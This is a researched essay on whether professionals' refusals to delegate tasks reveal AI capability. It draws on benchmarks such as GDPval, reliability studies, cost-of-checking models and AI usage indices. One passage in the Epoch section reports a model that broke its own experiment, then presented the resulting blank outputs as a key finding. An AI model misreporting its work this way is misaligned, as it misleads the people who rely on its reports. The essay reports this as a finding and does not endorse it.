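# What the tasks professionals still refuse to delegate show about AI capability

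## Why refusals to delegate might measure AI ability

Delegating a task to an AI system means handing over the whole task and using the result without checking it in detail. In supervised use, the AI does some or all of the task, and a person reviews or corrects the result before anyone relies on it. Professionals also keep some tasks away from AI altogether. Some writers have proposed that these choices are a good measure of AI capability, meaning what a system can do under good test conditions, and a better one than benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems.

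The idea appeals to people partly because they are dissatisfied with benchmarks. Models keep reaching the top of new benchmarks, while AI's effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons for the mismatch. Test designers often compare new models with older models instead of with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for the test. Unlike a test designer, a lawyer who files an AI's draft unread loses something if the draft is wrong, and so has a reason to judge the AI accurately. But the lawyer also has reasons for caution that have little to do with the draft's quality, and most of the disagreement is about how much those reasons matter.

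### Two arguments from use

In *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning*, Drew Breunig (2025) advises readers to forget the benchmarks and "watch which decisions experts delegate to AI". He describes three postures people take toward AI. In avoidance, a person does not trust AI to help with a task and does not use it. In supervision, the person trusts AI to help but not to finish the job correctly, and so reviews the output carefully. In delegation, the person trusts AI to complete the task on its own. One person can take all three postures, depending on the task. Breunig's example is an expert programmer who kept AI away from steering the project and from writing in the programming language Rust, supervised it on test cases and project set-up, and let it reorganize existing tests and write command-line scripts alone.

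Breunig limited the claim to experts because observers learn little about the AI from what novices delegate. A novice with an app-building tool delegates nearly everything, perhaps because the novice could not supervise the AI anyway, or because the product is only a toy. An expert who stops checking could have gone on checking, and has presumably seen enough good results to stop. Breunig therefore focuses on which tasks experts begin to supervise and which they later stop supervising.

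Breunig's essay also contains much of the case against the thesis. He compared AI with online shopping. The first secure online purchase was in 1994, but only 22% of Americans had bought anything online by 2000, and 79% had by 2016. He thought the technology was the relatively easy part. Shoppers came to trust online buying because of PayPal, Amazon's guarantee on other sellers' goods and eBay's seller ratings, and because people they knew bought things without trouble. Counting shoppers in 2000 would therefore have greatly underestimated the quality of payment software. Breunig also expected many users to prefer to keep overseeing certain tasks, including payment integration and authentication, the code that checks who a user is. If he is right, a programmer could keep reviewing an AI's login code for years after the AI stopped making mistakes in it.

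In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AI sees only modest use outside programming because the models lack the abilities that broad economic value requires. People who expect fast progress often say instead that technology takes a long time to spread, an explanation Patel called "cope". His main support is a comparison with hiring. Companies take on new people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An AI with a human worker's abilities would be much easier to take on, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could start more copies once one had proved itself. Patel also cited the writer Steven Byrnes's point that highly skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, so an AI with the same abilities should too. Knowledge workers together earn tens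 of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel reasoned that firms would already be spending trillions on AI if it could do their work. The revenue of AI companies was orders of magnitude short of that.

Patel argues that the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answers that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human worker can learn each from experience and a few words of correction.

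This is a good argument against the view that AI already equals a human worker across the board, which was Patel's target. He was writing about artificial general intelligence, which he took to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The argument is weaker evidence about any single task, because a firm may leave an AI unused on a task the AI does well if that task is part of a job the AI cannot do whole. The comparison with immigrants also omits that a new employee can hold a license, sign a document and take the blame for it, while an AI cannot, however able it is.

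Both writers rely on what economists call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 as a way to study consumers without having to ask what they were thinking. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when a different basket was affordable at the same prices, the purchase shows that the shopper prefers the basket they bought. The theory also requires consistency, meaning that if prices change, the shopper should not pick the rejected basket while the preferred one is still affordable.

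The method works less well when outcomes are uncertain, because a choice then reflects both a belief and a value, and one observation cannot separate them. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Similarly, a professional who will not delegate may believe that the AI errs often, or that it errs rarely but with consequences she dreads. Revealed reliance is what people's choices to use, check or withhold AI imply about how far they trust it, and trust in this sense combines belief and value.

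### Testing ability directly

Another approach is to test AI directly on real work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, introduces a benchmark built from professional tasks and justifies it by arguing that adoption lags behind capability. It cites electricity, airplanes and computers, which each took years or decades to spread from invention to general use because regulation, culture and procedures had to change first. Adoption rates and usage figures therefore trail behind what a technology can do, while a direct test can measure its ability before people adopt it. If this reasoning is right, AI systems may at any given time be able to handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap that researchers call a deployment overhang.

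GDPval covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a drawing. In one task, an audio technician has to make a one-page stage plot for a touring band, showing the position of every amplifier, microphone and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

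OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks. To score these, other experts in the same occupation receive the request and rank two or more deliverables without knowing which came from a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work beats or ties the professional's. The score is noisy, since two human experts agreed only 71% of the time.

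In the first round, GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and GPT-5 one of 39%, while Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, was discussing a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Scores for the end of 2026 are harder to determine because the most current ranking doesn't include professionals' work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares the models' deliverables only with one another, and converts the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but the three are effectively tied because the margins are about 26 points either way. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so under the usual Elo formula Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with it. The table doesn't show how often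 Opus 5.5 would beat a professional. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's scores on a different benchmark.

A win rate of 39% against people doesn't show how bad the other 61% of deliverables were. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to judge the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic because of errors such as wrong diagnoses or advice to commit fraud. Someone deciding whether to read the output before sending it mainly needs to know how bad the failures are likely to be.

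GDPval's test conditions are also easier than office work. Each request contains the full context, and the benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, a company's own software or talking to colleagues, which is roughly what Patel thinks most jobs consist of. GPT-5 did worse when GDPval cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving the model to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem. But GDPval also found that telling GPT-5 in general terms to check its formatting and accuracy raised its win rate by five percentage points, so a professional who tried the model without that instruction saw less than it could do.

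Hong and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to the question a manager faces. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and the researchers wrote that they would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a human had submitted it. Some failures were not obvious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models under study. Hong (2026) reported in a follow-up article that none of the six models in a later round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2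 Astra, met the employee standard.

One result at Epoch fits Breunig's account. The team dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It began using AI for this step almost as soon as the model could do it. But conditions favored quick adoption, because the people who ran the test also decided whether to use the AI, and they can spot a poor chart by looking at it.

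Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores and use move together more widely. According to Newsroom America's summary of research that OpenAI released on December 2, 2026, weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November, and the researchers linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use. However, OpenAI sells the models, and a count of requests does not distinguish checked answers from unchecked ones. Estimates of exposure, meaning how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up whether or not anyone uses it, have a similar limit because they do not measure whether workers have decided to stop checking.

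### Reliability and the cost of checking

Professionals can reasonably refuse to delegate a task to an AI system with a high average score, because the average doesn't show how the system's failures are distributed. Reliability is how consistently a system gets a task right across repeated runs and changing conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats it as separate from capability, using categories taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failure has serious consequences. The paper examines whether an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its instructions or tools, and can tell when it is likely to fail. It also examines how much harm the agent's failures do.

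Their measure of consistency shows why this matters for delegation. They run each task five times, take the share of successes s, and compute (2s − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on that task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both right 80% of the time over ten tasks. One solves the same eight tasks on every run and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds on four runs out of five at every task, so its consistency is 0.36. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives them the same score. But a professional who has worked with the first agent can hand over the eight tasks it solves and keep the other two, while with the second she has to check everything or risk missing errors.

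Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. In recent models, stated confidence matched actual success noticeably better, which should help users decide what to check. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and newer releases have since overtaken its newest models,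 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The authors concluded that agents should have to be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone. They think human review let coding assistants spread so widely despite their unreliability.

Review has a price, though. Verification cost is the time and expertise it takes to find out whether a piece of work is right, and the appendix to GDPval has unusually concrete figures for it. On the published tasks a professional needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. An expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, just to judge an AI's deliverable. Going by the cost of producing the deliverable alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues then supposed that a professional tries the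 AI once, reviews the result, and redoes the task by hand if it falls short. With M for the cost of running the model, R for review, H for the professional's own work and w for the model's win rate, the expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5 that comes to roughly $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which reduces the saving from a factor of 474 to 1.18. For GPT-4o, with its win rate of 12.5%, the same procedure cost more than doing the work unaided. The break-even win rate is about 24%, nearly all of it due to the cost of review. The formula doesn't account for serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, as the paper acknowledges.

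*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around checking. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage, multiplied by the feedback delay and divided by the expert's experience. Feedback delay is the time before anyone can see whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience speeds up checking, but experienced people charge more, so hiring a better checker doesn't always make checking cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu use this to explain why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can check the output in seconds.

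If they are right, professionals may hold on to a task because its errors take years to surface, however good the AI is. The model also implies that heavy delegation can be poor evidence of ability. Where AI work is cheap and checking it is expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use the output unchecked, because doing so is profitable for each firm even as hidden errors accumulate. They call this region the runaway risk zone. Heavy delegation there would be a sign that nobody can afford to find out whether the work is good, much as with Breunig's novices. The argument is theoretical and depends on the assumption that human checking cannot grow as fast as AI output. They reject using AI to check AI because the checker may share the blind spots of the system that did the work, which would create false confidence. That objection is weaker when the checker is a proof assistant or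 a test suite, which does not share those blind spots.

### The choice as three expected costs

A small calculation brings reliability, stakes and checking together. A professional has a task and three options, which match Breunig's postures: do it herself, let an AI do it and use the result unread, or let an AI do it and review the result. Her own work costs h and is right with probability q. The AI's work costs c and is right with probability p. An error that reaches the client costs L. Review costs r and catches a share d of the AI's errors, and fixing an error that she has caught costs k. The expected costs are:

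- own work: h + (1 − q)L
- AI without review: c + (1 − p)L
- AI with review: c + r + (1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dk]

The bracket in the last line covers the cases where the AI makes an error. Either the review misses the error and the full loss follows, or the review catches it and she has to repair it.

Suppose a professional's own work costs $100 and is right 97% of the time, while the AI's costs $2 and is right 95% of the time. Review costs $30 and catches 80% of errors, and each repair costs $40. The table gives the expected cost of each option for a task where an error costs $500 and one where it costs $50,000.

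| | Error costs $500 | Error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Own work | $115 | $1,600 |
| AI without review | $27 | $2,502 |
| AI with review | $38.60 | $533.60 |

She should delegate the small task, even though the AI makes more mistakes than she does, and supervise the AI on the large one. The AI and its error rate are the same for both tasks.

Review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, (1 − p)d(L − k), is greater than its cost r. She should therefore stop reviewing once p rises above 1 − r/[d(L − k)], which is 91.8% for the $500 task and 99.92% for the $50,000 one. If an AI improved from 95% to 99.9% on the $50,000 task, its errors would fall fiftyfold, but she would still be right to read everything it produced. Someone tracking her delegation would therefore see no change.

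The same can be done for avoidance. Working alone beats supervised AI only when p is quite low, so each posture corresponds to a band of values for p:

| Cheapest posture | Error costs $500 | Error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | p below 37.1% | p below 84.4% |
| Supervision | 37.1% to 91.8% | 84.4% to 99.92% |
| Delegation | above 91.8% | above 99.92% |

The bands can also move while the AI and the stakes stay the same. If better software cut the cost of review from $30 to $5, the threshold for delegating the $500 task would rise from 91.8% to 98.6%, and a professional who had been delegating to the 95% AI would sensibly start checking its work again.

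Sometimes nobody can review the AI's work, because no one has the time or expertise or because its quality will become clear only years later. Suppose this is true of the $50,000 task, and the AI gets it right 97.5% of the time. Using the AI has an expected cost of $2 + 0.025 × $50,000, or $1,252, against $1,600 for doing the work herself, so she uses it. But suppose she counts the AI's errors double. Clients may forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's, her insurer may not cover the AI's errors, or she may find them more embarrassing. The AI's expected cost is then $2,502, and she refuses it even though it makes fewer mistakes than she does. The refusal is sensible if her insurer won't cover the AI's errors, since they then cost her more. If she is only avoiding embarrassment, her clients end up with more errors.

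An observer who knew all the dollar figures, and assumed that she weighs every error alike, would wrongly infer from her refusal that she thinks the AI is right less than 96.8% of the time, when she thinks it is right 97.5% of the time. An observer who knew about the doubling would infer only that she puts it below 98.4%, which is true but not very informative. A refusal shows only that the professional believes the AI's reliability is below some ceiling, which depends on what an error would cost her and how heavily she counts it.

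## Tasks AI could do and tasks people give it

Studies that compare what AI could do with what people use it for usually break jobs into tasks. Most take the tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations in short statements such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". The current version has almost 19,000 statements. Surveyed workers have rated how important each task is to their job and how often they do it. Researchers can therefore score each task, average the scores for each occupation, and use employment statistics to combine the occupations into a national figure.

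### Exposure in theory and in use

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the O\*NET tasks for exposure in a 2023 paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, and later studies still use their scores. People and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes, at equal quality. On the version of the scale that later studies use most, a task scores 1 if the model alone could at least halve the time, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A high score means AI could make a worker much faster, not that it could do the task alone. A task that shrinks from two hours to one may still need the worker for the whole remaining hour. The scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023.

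Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set these scores against its own usage records in March 2026. It called the result observed exposure, the share of a job's tasks for which AI use actually appears in the records. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if Claude's users bring it up often enough at work. Tasks that people automate get full weight, and tasks on which they work together with Claude get half. In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure 33%. Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, gives the figures for other groups:

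| Occupation group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 94% | 28% |
| Office and administration | 90% | 34% |
| Legal | 89% | 20% |
| Architecture and engineering | 85% | about 4% |
| Sales | 62% | 27% |

Yanatma's observed figure for computing is slightly higher than the one in Anthropic's text, at 35.8%.

Part of each gap arises because observed exposure counts collaborative use at half weight. If people used Claude for every computing task but always as a collaborator, observed exposure would be 50%. An observed exposure of 33% could therefore mean that people use Claude for anywhere from a third to two-thirds of computing work. By the same reasoning, they use it for at most about 41% of legal work, so a large gap remains there whether or not that use is collaborative.

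The theoretical scores are a good guide to where AI use can occur, but not to how much occurs. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible account for 97% of the use Anthropic had recorded. However, engineers have only about a sixth of salespeople's observed exposure, despite having far higher theoretical exposure.

Anthropic suggested several causes for the gap, including the limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software, and the need for a person to verify some steps. Its example is a task involving drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues gave the highest score. Anthropic agreed that a language model could speed up the task but had never seen anyone use Claude for it.

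*Where can AI be used?* (2026) sorts AI products by the work activity they serve and finds a similar gap, with no products for activities such as authorizing, ordering, assigning and receiving. It suggests accountability, people's preferences and organizational habits as possible reasons. Authorizing something takes very little skill with words or data, so a lack of AI capability is not the most obvious reason that no product does it.

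### How often people hand over a whole task

Observed exposure measures whether people use AI for a task, but not how much of the task they give it. Anthropic's regular index of Claude use comes closer to measuring that. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers a million conversations from its chat product and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude itself sorted the anonymized transcripts. In what Anthropic calls a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.

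Directive conversations made up 32% of chat use and 64% of API use. The chat share had risen from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025, then fell to 32% within three months, although the models were improving. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It had also replaced the model that classifies conversations, a change it had found to have a modest effect.

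A directive conversation is not quite the same as delegation, because the record ends when Claude answers and doesn't show whether anyone checked the result. The API figure is weaker still, because each record holds only one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and leaves out any back-and-forth.

The January edition also estimated that Claude succeeded 67% of the time in chat and 49% on the API, again by Claude's own assessment, so the users who delegated more got worse results. Businesses may have reason to automate even tasks that Claude often fails, because they can check results by machine, rerun the task or discard failures, and may lose little when an email label is wrong. The difference may also be an artifact of grading single exchanges, since chat users can correct Claude before the conversation ends.

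Success rates fell as tasks got longer. On the API, the rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the rate fell much more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to people in a conversation breaking the work into steps and correcting course after each one. If that is right, supervision lets people use the same models on much longer tasks than they could safely hand over.

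These success rates can't replace a benchmark, as Anthropic acknowledges, because users choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the rate overstates how well Claude would do across the full range of work. A better model might not raise the rate, because people may bring it harder problems.

For the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a week in February 2026, three months after it released Claude Opus 4.5. Delegation had not increased. Collaborative use grew slightly in chat, and automated use fell sharply on the API, where the September 2025 edition had counted 77% of business use as automated. The mix of work had also changed, because programming was moving from chat to the API, where the coding tool Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and casual users were joining the chat product. The change in the totals therefore doesn't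 show that anyone had stopped delegating a task.

The March edition also compared users by experience, which bears on Breunig's view that experts' choices are the ones worth watching. People who had signed up at least six months earlier used Claude more for work and gave it more demanding tasks. They were much less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and leave it alone, and more likely to go back and forth over a draft. Their success rate was also about five percentage points higher. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of task, and about four when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

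Anthropic had guessed a year earlier that automated use would be more typical of sophisticated users, and it wrote that these results point against that guess. The results may show that people learn where their own attention improves the work. But people who got nothing out of Claude had probably left before the six months were up, and early adopters may always have worked differently. Signing up early also doesn't make someone an expert in the task, which is the kind of expertise Breunig meant.

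### The Agent Delegability Index

Exposure scores ask whether AI could speed up a task, and usage records show what people did with one company's product. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, asked instead whether an AI agent could take the task over. They published the Agent Delegability Index in October 2026. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET. The instructions told them to assume the agents publicly available that month, which can browse the web, run code, handle files and operate a computer, but have no body. Each task received one of four levels:

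| Level | What the agent can do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | It cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | It helps step by step while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | It completes substantial steps alone, but a person must do an essential step or review the work | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | It completes the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

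The two models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower level for those. They then weighted the tasks by importance and frequency, to approximate working time, and the occupations by employment in 146 countries. They concluded that 35.2% of work time worldwide is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable. The share that is at least partly delegable was 51.9% in the United States and 27.8% in India, because more of India's workers have manual jobs.

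Only the 2.5% is strictly delegation. Most of the 35.2% is supervised use, since the definition of partial delegation allows for a person who reviews everything. Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Very short tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity, and long ones tend to include at least one step that needs a person. The models also estimated these times, so the 12-minute peak is not based on measured durations.

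The models also flagged four barriers that can keep a task below full delegation. The physical barrier applies when someone has to be present or handle objects. Accountability applies when the law, a license or liability requires a person to perform or sign the work. Trust applies when the task depends on care, persuasion or confidence between people who meet in person. Access applies when the task needs systems, data or places that an agent cannot normally reach.

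In manual and service jobs the main barrier is physical, and it applies to 94.1% of the work of laborers, cleaners and others in elementary occupations. In office jobs the most common barrier is access, which applies to 64.2% of professionals' work and 74.0% of managers'. Accountability is a barrier for 44.8% of professionals' work but only 10.8% of clerical work, and trust is a barrier for 50.2% and 18.0%, respectively. Clerical work has by far the largest share that can be fully delegated, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño attribute to those two barriers being rare there.

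Access and accountability have little to do with how well a model reasons. An agent that could reconcile a company's accounts cannot do so until somebody gives it a login. The models were instructed to judge technical feasibility and disregard what the law allows. But the paper's own example of a barrier is a radiology report, which falls short of full delegation because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign. The 2.5% therefore reflects both limits on what agents can do and rules about who may do the work. A task can have several barriers, and the paper counts each one separately, so the figures don't show how many tasks would become fully delegable if one were removed.

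### How far to trust the ratings

Language models made these ratings, and the results depend heavily on which model was used and also on its instructions. The partly delegable share would be 51.4% with Haiku 5.5 alone and 35.3% with Sonnet 5.5 alone. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under neutral instructions and 56.8% when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools. Each model was fairly consistent when asked the same question twice, so random variation doesn't explain these differences.

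*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) criticizes this line of research for relying on ratings that models produce without outside evidence. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño partly addressed this objection by having a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate the 1,500 tasks with web search. Its ratings mostly matched those of the other two. But all three models come from the same company, as do the usage records later compared with the index, so they could all reflect the same assumptions about which work suits AI.

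Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also checked the models' ratings against people's judgment. A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with help from students, rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and chose the same level as the models on 71% of them. Of the 50 tasks that people rated as fully delegable, the models rated 42 as partially delegable. According to the paper, almost all of that disagreement was about whether a person still needs to check work that an agent can complete. The share of fully delegable work thus depends heavily on a judgment that neither the models nor the people could test, because the index contains no trials of agents doing the tasks.

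Across occupations, the index correlates at 0.93 with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Before collecting the ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had written that a correlation above 0.80 would mean the index adds little beyond exposure, and they accepted that it does not offer a new ranking of occupations. The index's correlation with observed Claude use is lower, at 0.69. Squaring the correlations shows that the index shares about 86% of its variation with exposure and 48% with use. The correlation with use may be lower partly because the ratings assume the agents of October 2026, while the usage figures come from a 2025 paper.

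### Missing ability or slow adoption

Patel attributes AI's modest use to missing ability, and OpenAI's GDPval paper attributes it to slow adoption. Either could explain the gap between what AI could do and what people give it. A task's absence from the logs is weak evidence for either explanation, because people may have refused to use AI for it, never thought of trying, or used another company's product. Some tasks are also too rare to reach Anthropic's minimum count, which is why 30% of US workers have an observed exposure of zero.

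Claude's users also don't represent the whole workforce. Computing tasks make up about a third of Claude's chat conversations, while computing jobs are 4% of US employment, according to the June 2026 index (Anthropic, 2026). The chat samples in the January edition came from free and individual paid plans, so they leave out people who use Claude through an employer's subscription. The API records cover only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic. A law firm could therefore use AI for half its research without appearing in any of these figures.

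Direct tests on the same kind of tasks give some support to the slow adoption explanation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based O\*NET tasks. According to MIT Sloan, the workers judged whether each output was at least minimally sufficient without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. No occupation group in Anthropic's data has an observed exposure close to that. But a 70% success rate only justifies using AI with supervision. In the previous section's worked example, AI had to be 91.8% accurate before a professional could sensibly leave its work on a $500 task unread.

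Comparing US states gives a cleaner test. People in every state can use the same Claude models, so a state that catches up with the others in use per person cannot be doing so because Claude is better at its tasks. The March index reports that the top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. The mix of jobs in a state hardly changes in six months, so the most likely explanation is that the habit of using Claude spread. These figures cover all use, including recipes and sports scores, so they are only weak evidence about delegation at work.

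Comparisons between countries don't separate the two explanations nearly as well. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño expected middle-income countries to use Claude less than their mix of jobs would predict, but found that they didn't. Across 101 countries, use and delegability correlated at 0.86. But rich countries have both more office work and more money for AI subscriptions, so this correlation would appear whether people were responding to what the models can do or to their own incomes.

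Interviews also point toward slow adoption. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers talked to people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often meant reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI, which takes time. The June index reports that people give Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat even when it produces the same kind of output, so the autonomy they give it depends on the product as well as the model.

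Slow adoption alone does not easily explain why experienced users hand over less than beginners do. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, they should hand over more. AI's success rate falls on long tasks, which suggests that they often have good reason to hand over less. In Anthropic's June survey, workers' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI can do fell between observed and theoretical exposure.

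Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected about 888,000 "skill" files that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with instructions for an agent to carry out a recurring piece of work. They measured how closely the files' descriptions matched O\*NET tasks. Occupations with close matches tended to be those that AI could technically handle, with a rank correlation of 0.56, while the correlation with observed Claude use was only 0.26. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that writing such a file takes effort, so people do it where they expect the agent to work, whereas typing a question into a chat window takes almost no effort. However, the files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, so a file for accounting may have been written by a programmer with no knowledge of the profession.

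Occupations with higher wages had closer matches up to the bachelor's degree level, but among occupations that require a master's degree or more, higher wages went with weaker matches. This held even after Lee and colleagues adjusted for how far available AI tools could help with the work. They suggest that such tasks may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals have enough control over their work to decide how quickly to automate it. The second possibility would be a refusal of the kind Breunig has in mind. But five of the 20 occupations with the weakest matches are oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists, who are highly paid and work with their hands. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for that difference. Lee and colleagues write that telling their explanations apart will take repeated measurements over time.

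## What workers report delegating and want to keep

Usage records show which tasks people bring to AI, but not why they leave others out. Researchers can ask workers directly, but most large surveys measure only adoption, meaning whether a person or firm uses AI at all.

### What adoption figures count

The polling firm Gallup regularly asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI at work. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, as of August 2026, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Gallup counts all of the 53% as AI users, including people who use it only a few times a year.

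The U.S. Census Bureau instead surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of them used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By early October the figure was 24.6%, according to a chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The software developer Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that it was about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.

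The wording of the question greatly affects these figures. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and about 30% said yes by February 2026. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. Willison wondered whether the new name would change the answers.

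Estimates of AI use also depend on whom a survey counts. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) describes an April 2026 note from the Federal Reserve (2026) that compared three measures from the end of 2025. About 18% of businesses used AI by the Census count, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and an Atlanta Fed survey gave 78%. The Census count weights all firms equally. The Atlanta Fed weights them by number of employees, so when an executive says that a large company uses AI somewhere, its whole workforce counts. The executives themselves may use AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

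None of these figures separates delegation from supervised use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a high school art teacher in California who scribbles a note to a parent, tells a chatbot what tone she wants, rereads the result and asks for another edit if it isn't right. The figures put her in the same category as a colleague who sends the chatbot's version without reading it.

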